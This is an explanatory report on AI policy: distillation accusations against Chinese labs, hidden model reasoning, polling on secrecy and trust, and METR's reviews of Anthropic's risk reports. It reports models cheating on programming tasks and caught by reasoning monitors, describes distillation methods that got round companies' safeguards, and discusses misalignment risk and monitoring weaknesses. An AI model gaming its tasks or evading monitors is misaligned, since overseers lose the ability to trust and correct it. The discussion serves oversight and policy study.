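Here x is the prompt, yₜ is the next word or part of a word in the teacher's answer, and q is the probability the student assigns to it. If that probability is 0.5, the word adds 0.69 to L, and if it is 0.9, the word adds 0.11. Reasoning is valuable because it gives the student many steps to imitate, while an answer to a mathematics problem without reasoning may be one number.

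The teacher can also grade the student's attempts, and the student learns from the grades by reinforcement learning. This can teach the student to solve problems in its own way, so it may look much less like a copy.

### The accusations against Chinese labs

In *DeepSeek Unmasked*, its April 2025 report, the House China committee called it highly likely that DeepSeek had distilled American models to make R1. OpenAI told the committee that DeepSeek employees had circumvented its safeguards to extract reasoning. The first detailed figures came in February 2026 from Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), which accused three labs of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic has since made larger claims:

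| Date of claim | Accused | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | DeepSeek | Over 150,000 |
| February 2026 | Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million |
| February 2026 | MiniMax | Over 13 million |
| June 2026 | Alibaba | 28 million |
| September 2026 | Moonshot AI | Over 23 million, from May to July |
| September 2026 | Alibaba | Over 151 million, from May to July |

The June figure comes from Ofonagoro (2026), in *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*, and the later Alibaba figure from The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*. The two figures may overlap. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* reports the September claims about Moonshot, including that it secretly forwarded its customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as Kimi's. Ruberry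 (2026), in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, reported on September 30 that OpenAI had also accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation.

In its February post, Anthropic says it traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers, and that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. The company shared technical details with other labs and the authorities, but the post contains no account records, so the public has to trust Anthropic's attribution.

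It is also hard to tell how much the copying helped. DeepSeek trained V3, the model underlying R1, on 14.8 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), and 150,000 answers would be a tiny fraction of that. But late in R1's training, DeepSeek used only about 800,000 examples to teach it to reason and write well, and 150,000 good answers would be a large addition to that set. Mahmood (2026), in *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*, argues that distillation would explain why Chinese models consistently remain a few months behind. A shortage of chips could produce the same pattern, and Mahmood concedes that the effect of distillation is hard to estimate.

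The House Select Committee on China published a second investigation in April 2026, announced in *Select Committee Investigation Reveals China's History of AI Chip Smuggling* (2026). Its figures for the volume of copying come from the companies, but it also describes the market that supplies access. One reseller, Chatfire, handled more than $1 million of model use a day and supplied over 70 smaller resellers. Another, CloseAI, advertised "model distillation training" and served Alibaba, Tencent and two leading universities. The committee also cites Google's report of a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts against Gemini, and notes that the attacks Google saw were not limited to China.

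In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI went further. Their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), names six companies, calls distillation the "critical core" of how they develop AI, and says the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes the advisory as the US government's most detailed public account so far.

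Some of those details are hard to reconcile with the models' release dates. The agencies write that DeepSeek used GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among other models, to train R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September. DeepSeek could have used them for later versions of V3, but not in the period the agencies give. The agencies also write that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. Fable 5 was on sale for less than three weeks before Moonshot released K3, so it could have influenced only the end of K3's training. These discrepancies do not show that either company is innocent, but they weaken the claim that copying is the core of Chinese AI.

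China's Commerce Ministry called the allegations groundless and threatened countermeasures if Washington used them to suppress Chinese companies, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026). A spokesperson described distillation as a common, neutral practice that American companies use too. That defense does not address the alleged fake accounts. DeepSeek had made a more specific denial in 2025, when *Nature* reviewed its R1 paper. DeepSeek said that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning from OpenAI's models, although its training data included web pages that might contain answers from those models. Alibaba had not replied to the state-run *Global Times* when *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) reported the June accusation.

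### What companies stopped showing

When OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, it hid the model's reasoning and showed users a summary. It said it had weighed the user's experience, its own competitive advantage and its ability to monitor the reasoning later. The Chinese lab DeepSeek then released R1, which showed its reasoning in full. Within three weeks, OpenAI was displaying more detailed summaries of o3-mini's reasoning, and Sam Altman publicly credited R1 with changing the company's mind.

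Google and Anthropic, by contrast, began showing less of their models' reasoning in May 2025. Google replaced the full reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Pro with summaries. Anthropic had shown all of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning, but with Claude 4 it began summarizing the longer passages, explaining in its documentation that this helped prevent misuse. Misuse includes both distillation and jailbreaking, and Anthropic had already warned that visible reasoning could make jailbreaking easier.

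Summaries slow copying but do not stop it. Anthropic describes how DeepSeek gave Claude finished answers and asked it to write out the reasoning that might have led to them.

Outside safety researchers lost a good way to catch a model misbehaving. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI used one model to monitor another for cheating on programming tasks. The monitor caught 95 percent of the cheating with access to the other model's reasoning and 60 percent with access only to its actions. OpenAI's staff could run this experiment because they had the full text of the reasoning. Outsiders who want to repeat it on a leading American model have to work from a summary, which may omit the sentence containing the plan to cheat. Their alternative is to study a Chinese open model.

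Researchers may also find it harder to get an account. Because distillers had often gained access through educational accounts and security research programs, Anthropic tightened its checks on both. The checks are reasonable, but honest graduate students now have to prove more than before.

The agencies' advice could do more damage. They recommend that companies "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillers. *US security agencies tell AI firms to degrade answers* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that they want companies to do this without telling the user. If companies refused openly, distillers would know to switch accounts, whereas slightly worse answers would spoil their training data without their noticing.

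A safety test can look like distillation. Suppose a team tests whether a model will help with 500 dangerous requests, wording each one in 20 ways. It sends 10,000 similar prompts from a few new accounts. Anthropic lists high volume, repetition and a narrow focus as signs of distillation. If the company gave this team worse answers, the team might understate how dangerous the model is and never find out. Researchers could register their tests with the company, but then the company would know when they were testing its model.

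### From controlling weights to promoting them

US policy on model weights changed direction within six months in 2025. In January, the Biden administration issued a rule that required a license to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, about five times the usual estimate for GPT-4. The rule exempted published weights and closed models weaker than the best open one. Officials judged that the benefits of open models outweighed their risks for the time being. The largest open model then, from Meta, had been trained with less than half the threshold number of operations.

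On May 13, two days before most companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it was withdrawing the rule. The Commerce Department said the rule, which also limited chip exports to most of the world, would have stifled innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries.

In July 2025, the White House's AI Action Plan endorsed open models, saying they had "geostrategic value" because they could become the standard for businesses and universities around the world. The administration wanted that standard to be American, but the plan let developers decide whether to publish their weights. Apart from better access to computing power for researchers and startups, it proposed little that would change a company's finances. A year later the administration's review framework reportedly exempted open-weight models.

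Some American companies have presented their open models as a response to Chinese ones. Soon after DeepSeek released R1, Altman wrote that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about openness. In August 2025, OpenAI published the weights of two gpt-oss models, which he described as part of an American open system based on democratic values. On December 1, 2026, Amazon presented Ergo as an American alternative to Chinese models, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026). Ergo passed 65 percent of the tasks on Amazon's own coding test, compared with 85 percent for Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 5.5, at a tenth of the cost. But Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro beat Ergo on two other coding tests.

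### Commercial or national rivalry

If rivalry with China drives a company's disclosure decisions, the company would probably withhold information that would help a Chinese lab but share it with Americans it trusts. It would probably become more secretive as Chinese labs catch up, and sometimes lose money for the sake of security. If ordinary commercial rivalry drives those decisions, the company would probably withhold the same information from American competitors, and start doing so as soon as anyone threatens its business. It would probably publish when openness attracts customers, and withhold anything that might help someone sue it.

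| Decision | Better explanation | Evidence besides stated motives |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI withholds GPT-4's details, 2023 | Commercial | Its closest rivals were American |
| OpenAI hides o1's reasoning, 2024 | Commercial | DeepSeek had not yet released R1 |
| OpenAI shows fuller summaries, 2025 | Commercial | The change came within three weeks of R1 |
| Google and Anthropic summarize reasoning, 2025 | Either | Little |
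| Anthropic refuses Chinese-owned customers, 2025 | National | It gave up revenue |
| OpenAI and Amazon publish weights, 2025 and 2026 | Either | Little |
| Companies withhold data sources and energy use | Commercial or legal | Much of it would not help a Chinese lab |

The clearest evidence that national rivalry influences US developers is Anthropic's refusal to sell to companies under Chinese ownership, even outside China. An Anthropic executive told the *Financial Times* in 2025 that the policy would cost the company hundreds of millions of dollars. The policy also has a commercial benefit, because it keeps Claude away from some of the labs most likely to copy it, but a company interested only in immediate sales would probably not have adopted such a broad policy.

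Anthropic has also acted against an American competitor, which suggests that China is not its only concern. In August 2025 it cut off OpenAI's access to Claude, saying that OpenAI's staff had broken Anthropic's terms by using its coding tools. It said OpenAI could still have access for safety tests.

The companies' own statements are almost the only evidence that competition from China led them to summarize their models' reasoning or release open models. Summaries protect Google from OpenAI as well as from DeepSeek. Amazon rents out the computers on which customers run open models, so it could make money from Ergo even without Chinese competitors. OpenAI published models weaker than the ones it sells, as a business would if it wanted to attract developers without losing paying customers. Altman and Amazon may well believe what they say about China, but they would have had a business reason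 to publish anyway.

Companies also have a reason to talk about China. Anthropic used its February post to argue for export controls, which would hold back its Chinese competitors. Within two months, Congress and the White House were treating distillation as a security problem. The House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved a bill against model theft on April 22 (CNAS, 2026), and the White House accused foreign actors of trying to steal American AI the next day (Ticong, *White House Says China-Linked Actors Tried to 'Steal American AI'*, 2026). A company that calls copying a national threat can get help from the FBI and the NSA that it could not expect in a dispute over its terms of service.

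AI companies limit their efforts to stop others from copying their models. Stricter identity checks would shut out more of the users who distill these models, but Toner (2026) told a Senate committee that companies have to balance preventing misuse against keeping their products easy to use.

National rivalry better explains the government's own disclosures. The NSA normally says little about what it knows, but in September it published a list of the models it believes each Chinese company copied. CAISI publishes reports on Chinese models but not on new American ones. In both cases officials released information that might persuade people to distrust Chinese AI.

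Competing with Chinese developers or with one another doesn't give US companies a good reason to hide a model's reasoning from safety researchers who agree to keep it confidential. In 2025, OpenAI let METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, read GPT-5's reasoning while hiding it from customers. Other companies could do the same without revealing their models' reasoning to DeepSeek or one another.

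## What surveys and experiments show about secrecy and public trust

Critics, including Americans for Responsible Innovation in its coalition letter, predict that the secret US review framework will reduce public trust in the government. The prediction is plausible, but nobody seems to have tested it. Pollsters have asked Americans many questions about AI safety and competition with China, and political scientists have run experiments on secrecy in foreign policy, but hardly anyone has combined the two subjects.

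### Polls on safety, speed and testing

In 2025 Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a group that promotes American technological competitiveness, surveyed a nationally representative sample of US adults. Vigers and Lall report in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* that 80 percent wanted the government to keep its rules on AI safety and data security, even if AI developed more slowly as a result. Support was 88 percent among Democrats and 79 percent among Republicans. Only 9 percent of all respondents preferred to develop AI as quickly as possible with fewer rules. The wording may have raised support for the rules, since it combined AI safety with data security, which few people oppose.

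Most voters also favor safety when pollsters mention China. Balara (2025) reported for Fox News that 8 in 10 registered voters favored a careful approach, while 2 in 10 preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) describes an April survey of 2,702 registered voters, most of whom preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead.

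People sound more competitive when a question offers no trade-off. In RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), 72 percent of 2,000 adults rated the importance of US leadership at 6 or more out of 10. In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), 36 percent of adults believed in June that China was ahead in AI, and 12 percent believed the United States was.

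None of these questions is about secrecy. Someone who wants strict safety rules may be happy for the NSA to apply them in secret. Gallup's 2025 question about testing comes closer: 72 percent wanted independent experts to test AI systems before release, 48 percent wanted the government to do it, and 37 percent wanted each company to do it. Many people chose more than one option. But independent experts can work under secrecy terms, so this result does not show that people want the government to publish the findings.

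In a Pew survey of 5,119 American adults in February 2026, 67 percent had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and 59 percent said the same about companies using it responsibly, according to The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026). Even so, Gallup (2025) found that 96 percent of Americans thought the government should handle threats to national security from AI, and 62 percent thought it should take the lead over businesses.

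Confidence also depends on who is president. Pew Research Center reported in *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) that Democrats had become more doubtful than Republicans about the government's ability to regulate AI. If confidence changes with elections, it would be hard to attribute a fall in 2026 to secrecy.

The 2026 edition of Gallup's *SCSP American Priorities for AI* found in June that trust in AI was still low and had barely changed in a year, although more people considered themselves knowledgeable about it. This finding concerns trust in the technology rather than in the officials who test it, so it does not settle the matter either.

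### Does the national security label help?

Two polls from the spring of 2026 give a rough idea of how Americans respond to national security framing. The AI Policy Institute, which supports regulation, surveyed 1,007 likely voters on June 10 and 11, just before the Commerce Department's order to Anthropic. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports support for several kinds of testing:

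| Proposal | All voters | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory safety testing before release | 71% | 72% | 72% |
| A formal review process before release | 65% | 64% | 66% |
| Federal national security testing | 59% | 56% | 65% |

National security testing was the least popular of the three, and the only one on which the parties clearly differed. But the proposals differed in more than their labels, and the respondents came from opt-in online panels. The Institute for Family Studies' *Americans Want the White House to Safety Test AI* found no such gap in a May poll of 1,000 people, in which 88 percent of voters wanted AI evaluated for its effects on national security and 87 percent for its effects on children and families. These results suggest that the national security label adds little support for testing. Voters also want tests for dangers that Executive Order 14409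 leaves out.

Experiments are better than polls at isolating the effect of how an issue is framed, because researchers randomly assign who sees each framing. *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* (Zhang and Dafoe, 2019) reports an experiment in which some Americans read a short article urging heavy investment in AI to stay ahead of China. The article barely changed their views on military AI or on cooperation with China. A different article, warning that an arms race could cause a catastrophic war, reduced agreement with more military investment by 27 percent. But everyone in the experiment, including the comparison group, had first read that analysts believed an arms race was beginning, so the experiment could not measure how hearing about a race for the first time affects people's views.

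More recent work does not show how secrecy affects public trust. *Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates* describes a 2025 pilot in which 42 people estimated the chances of cooperation, about half of them after reading about a US-China crisis over AI. All 42 came from a single online community, and the pilot did not measure trust. In a much larger 2026 experiment, *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, people in seven countries chose between AI regulations whose features varied at random. The experiment varied whether rules were national or international, but not whether they were secret.

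### Secret information seems better

The best-known experiments on secrecy are evidence against the critics' claim. In three experiments, Travers, Van Boven and Judd found that people treat secrecy as a sign of quality (*The Secrecy Heuristic*, 2014). A 2013 article about the research, *how secrecy can distort data*, gives details of the first two.

In the first experiment, 97 Americans played State Department advisers who had to recommend whether the United States should support each of four foreign politicians. They read one good fact and one bad fact about each politician. The researchers told some people that the bad facts were classified and the good ones public, and told others the reverse. Support averaged 2.53 on a five-point scale when the bad facts were classified and 3.01 when the good facts were classified.

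In the second experiment, 56 students read two real government papers from the 1990s about a sale of military aircraft from Belarus to Peru. Students who believed the National Security Council's paper had once been secret rated its quality at 8 out of 11 on average, while those who believed it had always been public rated it at 6.89. In the third experiment, people also thought better of other people's decisions when they were based on secret information.

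The samples in these experiments were small, and the participants could read the secrets, which the public usually cannot. But the results suggest that an official who says "classified tests show this model is dangerous" may persuade more people than one who publishes the same tests. Partial disclosure may work similarly. *Unnamed but Reassuring* (2024) reports two experiments in which remarks from unnamed officials increased support for military action, apparently because people took them as a sign that the action would succeed.

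### People dislike secrecy but care more about results

In *Why So Secretive?*, Myrick asked whether Americans punish their government for acting in secret. In November 2018 she ran three experiments with about 1,000 adults each. Each person read two invented stories about a foreign crisis, such as one in which the United States decided to help rebels fight a dictator. The government told the public about the operation in one story and kept it completely secret in the other. People rated their approval from 1 to 7, then rated it again after learning whether the operation had worked.

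| Type of secrecy | Effect of secrecy before people knew the result | Effect of secrecy afterwards | Effect of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret operation (first experiment) | −0.60 | −0.16 | +1.20 |
| Secret operation (second experiment) | −0.57 | −0.29 | +1.21 |
| Secret even though experts agreed secrecy would not affect the outcome | −0.89 | −0.55 | +1.19 |

Secrecy lowered ratings of the government by more than half a point at first, but by much less once people knew how things had turned out. Success mattered two to eight times as much as secrecy in these comparisons. Myrick concludes that Americans have only a weak preference for transparency. People in a fourth sample, who read the whole story before giving a single rating, showed the same pattern.

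The last row matters most for AI because it is the closest to withholding the review rules, most of which would not help an attacker. People objected more strongly to pointless secrecy, and knowing the result removed less of their objection. *Public Reactions to Secret Negotiations in International Politics* (Myrick 2023), a later experiment on diplomacy, similarly found that people were more willing to accept secret talks that involved sensitive information than talks kept secret to avoid criticism at home. If the same holds for AI, the public might accept a classified hacking benchmark more readily than unpublished review rules.

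However, Myrick's participants learned whether the operation had succeeded, whereas the public may see only the failures of secret AI testing. If a test keeps a dangerous model off the market, the public sees nothing happen, but if a bad test lets one through, the public may see an attack. Officials who keep their results secret therefore get little credit for success, so the larger penalties in the first column may be the better guide.

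Myrick also measured approval of a single action, and Travers and colleagues measured the perceived quality of information. Neither measured trust in an institution, which the critics say secrecy damages. Someone can disapprove of one secret program and still trust the agency that runs it.

Research on ordinary government openness is more relevant, and it gives little support to the idea that transparency builds trust. In 2013 Stephan Grimmelikhuijsen and colleagues published matching experiments from the Netherlands and South Korea. Transparency had little effect on trust in government in either country, and some of the effects were negative, especially in South Korea. One possible reason is that people who see how officials reach a decision also see their doubts and compromises.

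### Trust and trustworthiness

A fall in trust is not always bad. The philosopher Onora O'Neill has long argued that the aim should be to trust people and institutions that deserve it and to distrust those that don't. An agency is trustworthy if it is competent, honest and reliable, but people may distrust an agency with these qualities or trust one without them.

Suppose the public can't see inside two AI testing programs, one careful and one careless. People can't tell them apart, so they rate their trust in each at 50 out of 100. Then both programs publish their methods and results. Trust in the careful program rises to 70, and trust in the careless one falls to 20. Average trust has dropped from 50 to 45, so in a poll, transparency would look like a failure. But people are safer, because they now rely on the careful program and ignore the careless one.

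Real disclosures can have a similar effect. People who looked up Mobile Fortify in the Department of Homeland Security's inventory in January 2026 learned that immigration agents were using the app before the agency had finished testing it. It was sensible for them to trust the department less afterwards. By contrast, people who believed the NSA's 1979 denial that it had weakened a public encryption standard were misled.

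The findings of Travers and colleagues look more worrying in this light. Calling a document "secret" made it seem better, which raised trust even though the document was no more trustworthy. Officials who cared only about being trusted could exploit this effect by classifying a weak evaluation and mentioning it often.

Critics would therefore do better not to rest their case on lost trust, because if polls showed no decline, the government could claim that the secrecy had done no harm. A stronger objection is that secrecy prevents people from finding out whether their trust is deserved. This would be true even if every poll showed that Americans were content.

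### Allies and foreign customers

Most of this evidence comes from Americans. Some polls cover allied publics, but they don't measure how American secrecy affects trust. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) surveyed 1,000 people in each of nine countries, including Britain, France, Germany and Taiwan, in January 2026, and measured their trust in major powers and their views on military AI. The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race* describes a Public First poll of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries. In 11 of them, a clear majority believed that China had overtaken the United States in AI, but the most capable country was not necessarily the most trusted.

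There seems to be no survey of how many allied officials now trust Washington less, so the evidence on allied governments consists of events. For example, the White House asked companies to keep new models from British testers until American officials had finished, but later reversed the request. This could easily have annoyed the British government.

The evidence on foreign customers is the weakest, even though they had the most obvious grievance when they lost two Anthropic models overnight in June. It consists mainly of comments from people in the industry and a jump in one Chinese company's share price. Contracts and usage figures would be more informative than a poll, since a bank that distrusts American suppliers can move its work elsewhere. Even those figures would not isolate the effect of secrecy, because customers lost access and got no explanation at the same time.

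### The missing study

The most useful study would measure trust in an AI testing program before and after it became secret. The June 2026 halt to CAISI's public reports made such a study possible. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) happened to ask its core questions about AI both before the halt, in February and March, and after it, from June 16 to July 19. But each wave had only about 1,300 people, so a change of less than four percentage points could easily be chance. A larger change would be hard to interpret, because Executive Order 14409 and the Anthropic shutdown came in the same month. Most people had also probably never heard of CAISI. The AI Policy Institute found in June that about two-thirds of each party supported authorizing the federal AI testing office, but people can support an office without trusting it, and the poll began the day after the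 *Wall Street Journal* reported the halt.

An experiment would cost less and give clearer results. Researchers could describe the same testing program to everyone, but randomly tell some people that it publishes its results, others that it keeps them secret to protect the country, and others that even its rules are secret. They could also vary whether the program was competent, to see whether disclosure helps people tell a good program from a bad one.

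Such an experiment would have to be large. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between two groups, researchers need roughly this many people in each:

n = 16 / d²

Here d is the difference divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much people's answers vary. Myrick's smallest effect in the table, 0.16 points, was less than a tenth of a standard deviation, so detecting it this way would take at least 1,600 people per group. An effect as large as her 0.60 would take a little over 100 per group. A small study that found no effect would therefore rule out only a large loss of trust from secrecy, and could easily miss a modest one.

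## Outside review of material the public cannot see

When a testing program must keep some material secret, independent reviewers can still check whether it deserves the public's trust. The usual compromise is to publish what is safe and let outsiders examine the rest. Anthropic has tried this with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and governments have done it for decades with inspectors and classified annexes.

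### METR's reviews of Anthropic

In August 2026 Anthropic published a 186-page report on the risks from its models between February and July. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment, meaning models that pursue aims their developers did not intend, from "very low" to "low". The company also admitted to an eleven-month gap in its filters against chemical and biological misuse, so the published report includes at least some information that reflects badly on it.

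The public version of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes a detailed appendix on how the company monitors its own staff's use of its models, but leaves out some examples. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that it also omits an incident that Claude was allowed to read about. Anthropic wanted to keep some details out of search indexes and AI training data, where future models might learn from them. This is a good reason to keep the details off the internet, but it doesn't justify withholding them from a reviewer who can keep them confidential.

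METR reviewers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) read the internal version of Anthropic's risk report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, they agreed as a best guess that the risk from misalignment had been low in July, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. The examples withheld from the public also made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

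Someone who read only the public version could therefore have reached the right conclusion for the wrong reason. The reason matters because models keep getting more capable, so a company that relies on its models' limited capabilities will need better safeguards soon, while one with excellent monitoring might not.

Redaction can mislead readers even if everyone is honest. Suppose a company has ten examples of its monitoring, six successes and four failures. It publishes all the successes but withholds three of the failures, because failures are the most useful to an attacker. Readers see six successes out of seven, or 86 percent, when the true figure is 60 percent. A reviewer can correct this impression without revealing the withheld examples by telling readers whether the missing evidence is favorable or unfavorable, as Jurkovic and colleagues did.

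METR's reviewers relied solely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it but did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments. The final review still contained harsh wording, which is some evidence that Anthropic's veto power did not intimidate the reviewers.

Two weeks later METR published a study based on much better access. From August 12 to October 29, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff examined Anthropic's internal data and conducted about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times.

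METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative from the public version. Anthropic said the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had secured the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what they concealed.

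METR's earlier reviews had raised fewer problems of this kind. In the first review, METR (2025) compared redacted and unredacted drafts of an Anthropic report on sabotage and found the redactions justified on balance. When reviewing a later report, on Opus 4.6, METR (2026) read five passages missing from the public version. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a study of four companies, states that the companies withheld nothing important to its conclusions beyond what it notes.

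| METR review | What METR could use | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| Automated research, May 2026 | Anthropic's report and some nonpublic material | Risk very low, but the report's evidence inadequate |
| Misalignment, October 2026 | Anthropic's internal report only | Risk low, but monitoring weaker than the public evidence suggested |
| Speed of progress, November 2026 | Eleven weeks of internal data and interviews | About twice the earlier rate |

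The May review shows how a reviewer can add information without revealing secrets. METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". METR also said it would probably have rejected the company's conclusion based on the report alone. It eventually agreed with the conclusion, partly because its own tests of the model supported it.

### Whether the reviewer can say no

Anthropic controls what METR can access. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is too close to the company and has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Gyges points out that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would have to withdraw from the audit.

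The terms have improved since Gyges wrote. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026), Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access like an employee's, and said that evaluators should hold no equity in the companies they evaluate. 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto the publication of their risk analysis. METR took no payment for the November study, only free use of Anthropic's models. But Anthropic could still refuse individual requests during that study and redact the result, and nothing on the public record obliges it to keep inviting METR back.

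Besides money and friendship, fear of losing access might lead a reviewer to go easy on a company. A reviewer without access can no longer warn anyone, so it may soften a criticism this year to keep its access next year. METR's published criticisms suggest that it has not done this to any great extent, though outsiders cannot see any criticisms it decided not to make. A legal right of access would remove most of the temptation. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the company's board, can demand an outside audit of the risk reports, but it had not done so when The Next Web wrote about the August report.

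*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) describes a problem that even a fully independent reviewer would face: nobody has settled rules for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Accountants check a company's books against settled rules, so two competent accountants should mostly agree. Without such rules, METR's verdicts rest heavily on judgment, and other researchers cannot test that judgment or turn it into a standard without seeing the evidence. METR concedes that its November study left readers relying on its judgment "much more than would be ideal", as Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, also acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check, but argued that the details could show other labs how to go faster.

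A safety-minded company could reasonably make McCandlish's argument, since faster competitors could make AI more dangerous, but a company that only wanted to protect its profits would make it too. Giving the same material to two or three reviewers with different outlooks, including a known critic, would help, because the public could at least see whether the reviewers agreed.

### What state laws say about redactions

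California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model. They may redact whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as the reasons for secrecy allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years.

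New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The bill legislators passed in June 2025 would have let state officials read a developer's safety plan with only the redactions that federal law required. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that legislators would rewrite it to follow California's law. The final version largely adopts California's redaction rules, including the duty to explain cuts and the five-year retention period.

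These duties are better than nothing, and in one respect stricter than the approach of the White House, which withheld its entire review framework. But the developer decides what to redact, and no outsider routinely compares the redacted version with the full one. Legislators removed a requirement for independent audits from SB 53 before passing it. California's emergency services office does receive confidential summaries of the risks from models that companies use internally, but these summaries are exempt from the state's public records law.

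"Trade secrets" is also a broad category. If SB 53 had applied to METR's November study, the category would probably have covered most of what Anthropic cut. But the law covers documents that developers publish to comply with it, not an outside reviewer's work. METR's right to disclose redactions came from its agreement with Anthropic. It is less clear whether SB 53 covers Anthropic's Risk Report, since the company has a separate "frontier compliance framework" alongside its own safety policy.

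Federal law could still override both states' laws. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal a state law. Preemption by Congress was still a proposal in late October 2026, when *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discussed a leaked draft bill from Anthropic that would have displaced significant parts of state law.

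### Classified annexes and cleared readers

Governments often publish an unclassified report and put the secrets in a classified annex. Five senators suggested this arrangement for the administration's answer about its AI review. It works only if the public part fairly summarizes the whole. In October 2002, US intelligence agencies gave Congress a classified estimate of more than 90 pages on Iraq's weapons and published a shorter paper. The Senate Intelligence Committee found in 2004 that the public paper had dropped caveats and left out some agencies' dissents. Senators could read the full estimate before they voted on the war, but reportedly no more than six read beyond its summary.

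Anthropic's August report had a milder version of this problem. The public version said that AI had made the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor". The two statements are compatible, but the public one sounds more certain. METR, which had read both, suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

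METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of July 15 had been low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The public learned this on November 5, almost four months after July 15.

People who read a classified annex may be unable to act on it. Members of Congress can see classified material because of their office, but their staff need clearances, and the executive branch sometimes restricts a briefing to a few members. In 2003, Senator Jay Rockefeller learned of a secret NSA surveillance program in such a briefing. He wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney that he was neither a technician nor a lawyer and could not consult anyone who was. He kept a sealed copy of the letter, which the public saw only after the *New York Times*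 revealed the program in 2005.

Critics with access to classified material can warn the public only vaguely. In 2011, Senator Ron Wyden said that when Americans discovered how their government had secretly interpreted the Patriot Act, "they will be stunned and they will be angry". He could not say what the interpretation was. Two years later, Edward Snowden's leaks showed that the NSA was collecting records of most Americans' phone calls. Wyden was right, but voters in 2011 could not tell whether he was exaggerating.

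Inspectors general, the watchdogs inside federal agencies, can do better because they can compare an official account with the files behind it. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general examined the FBI's applications to wiretap Carter Page, a former adviser to Trump's campaign, and found 17 significant errors and omissions. Judges on the secret surveillance court had approved all four applications after seeing only what the FBI chose to tell them. METR's October review relied on Anthropic's own account, much as the judges had relied on the FBI's. Its November study was closer to the inspector general's review.

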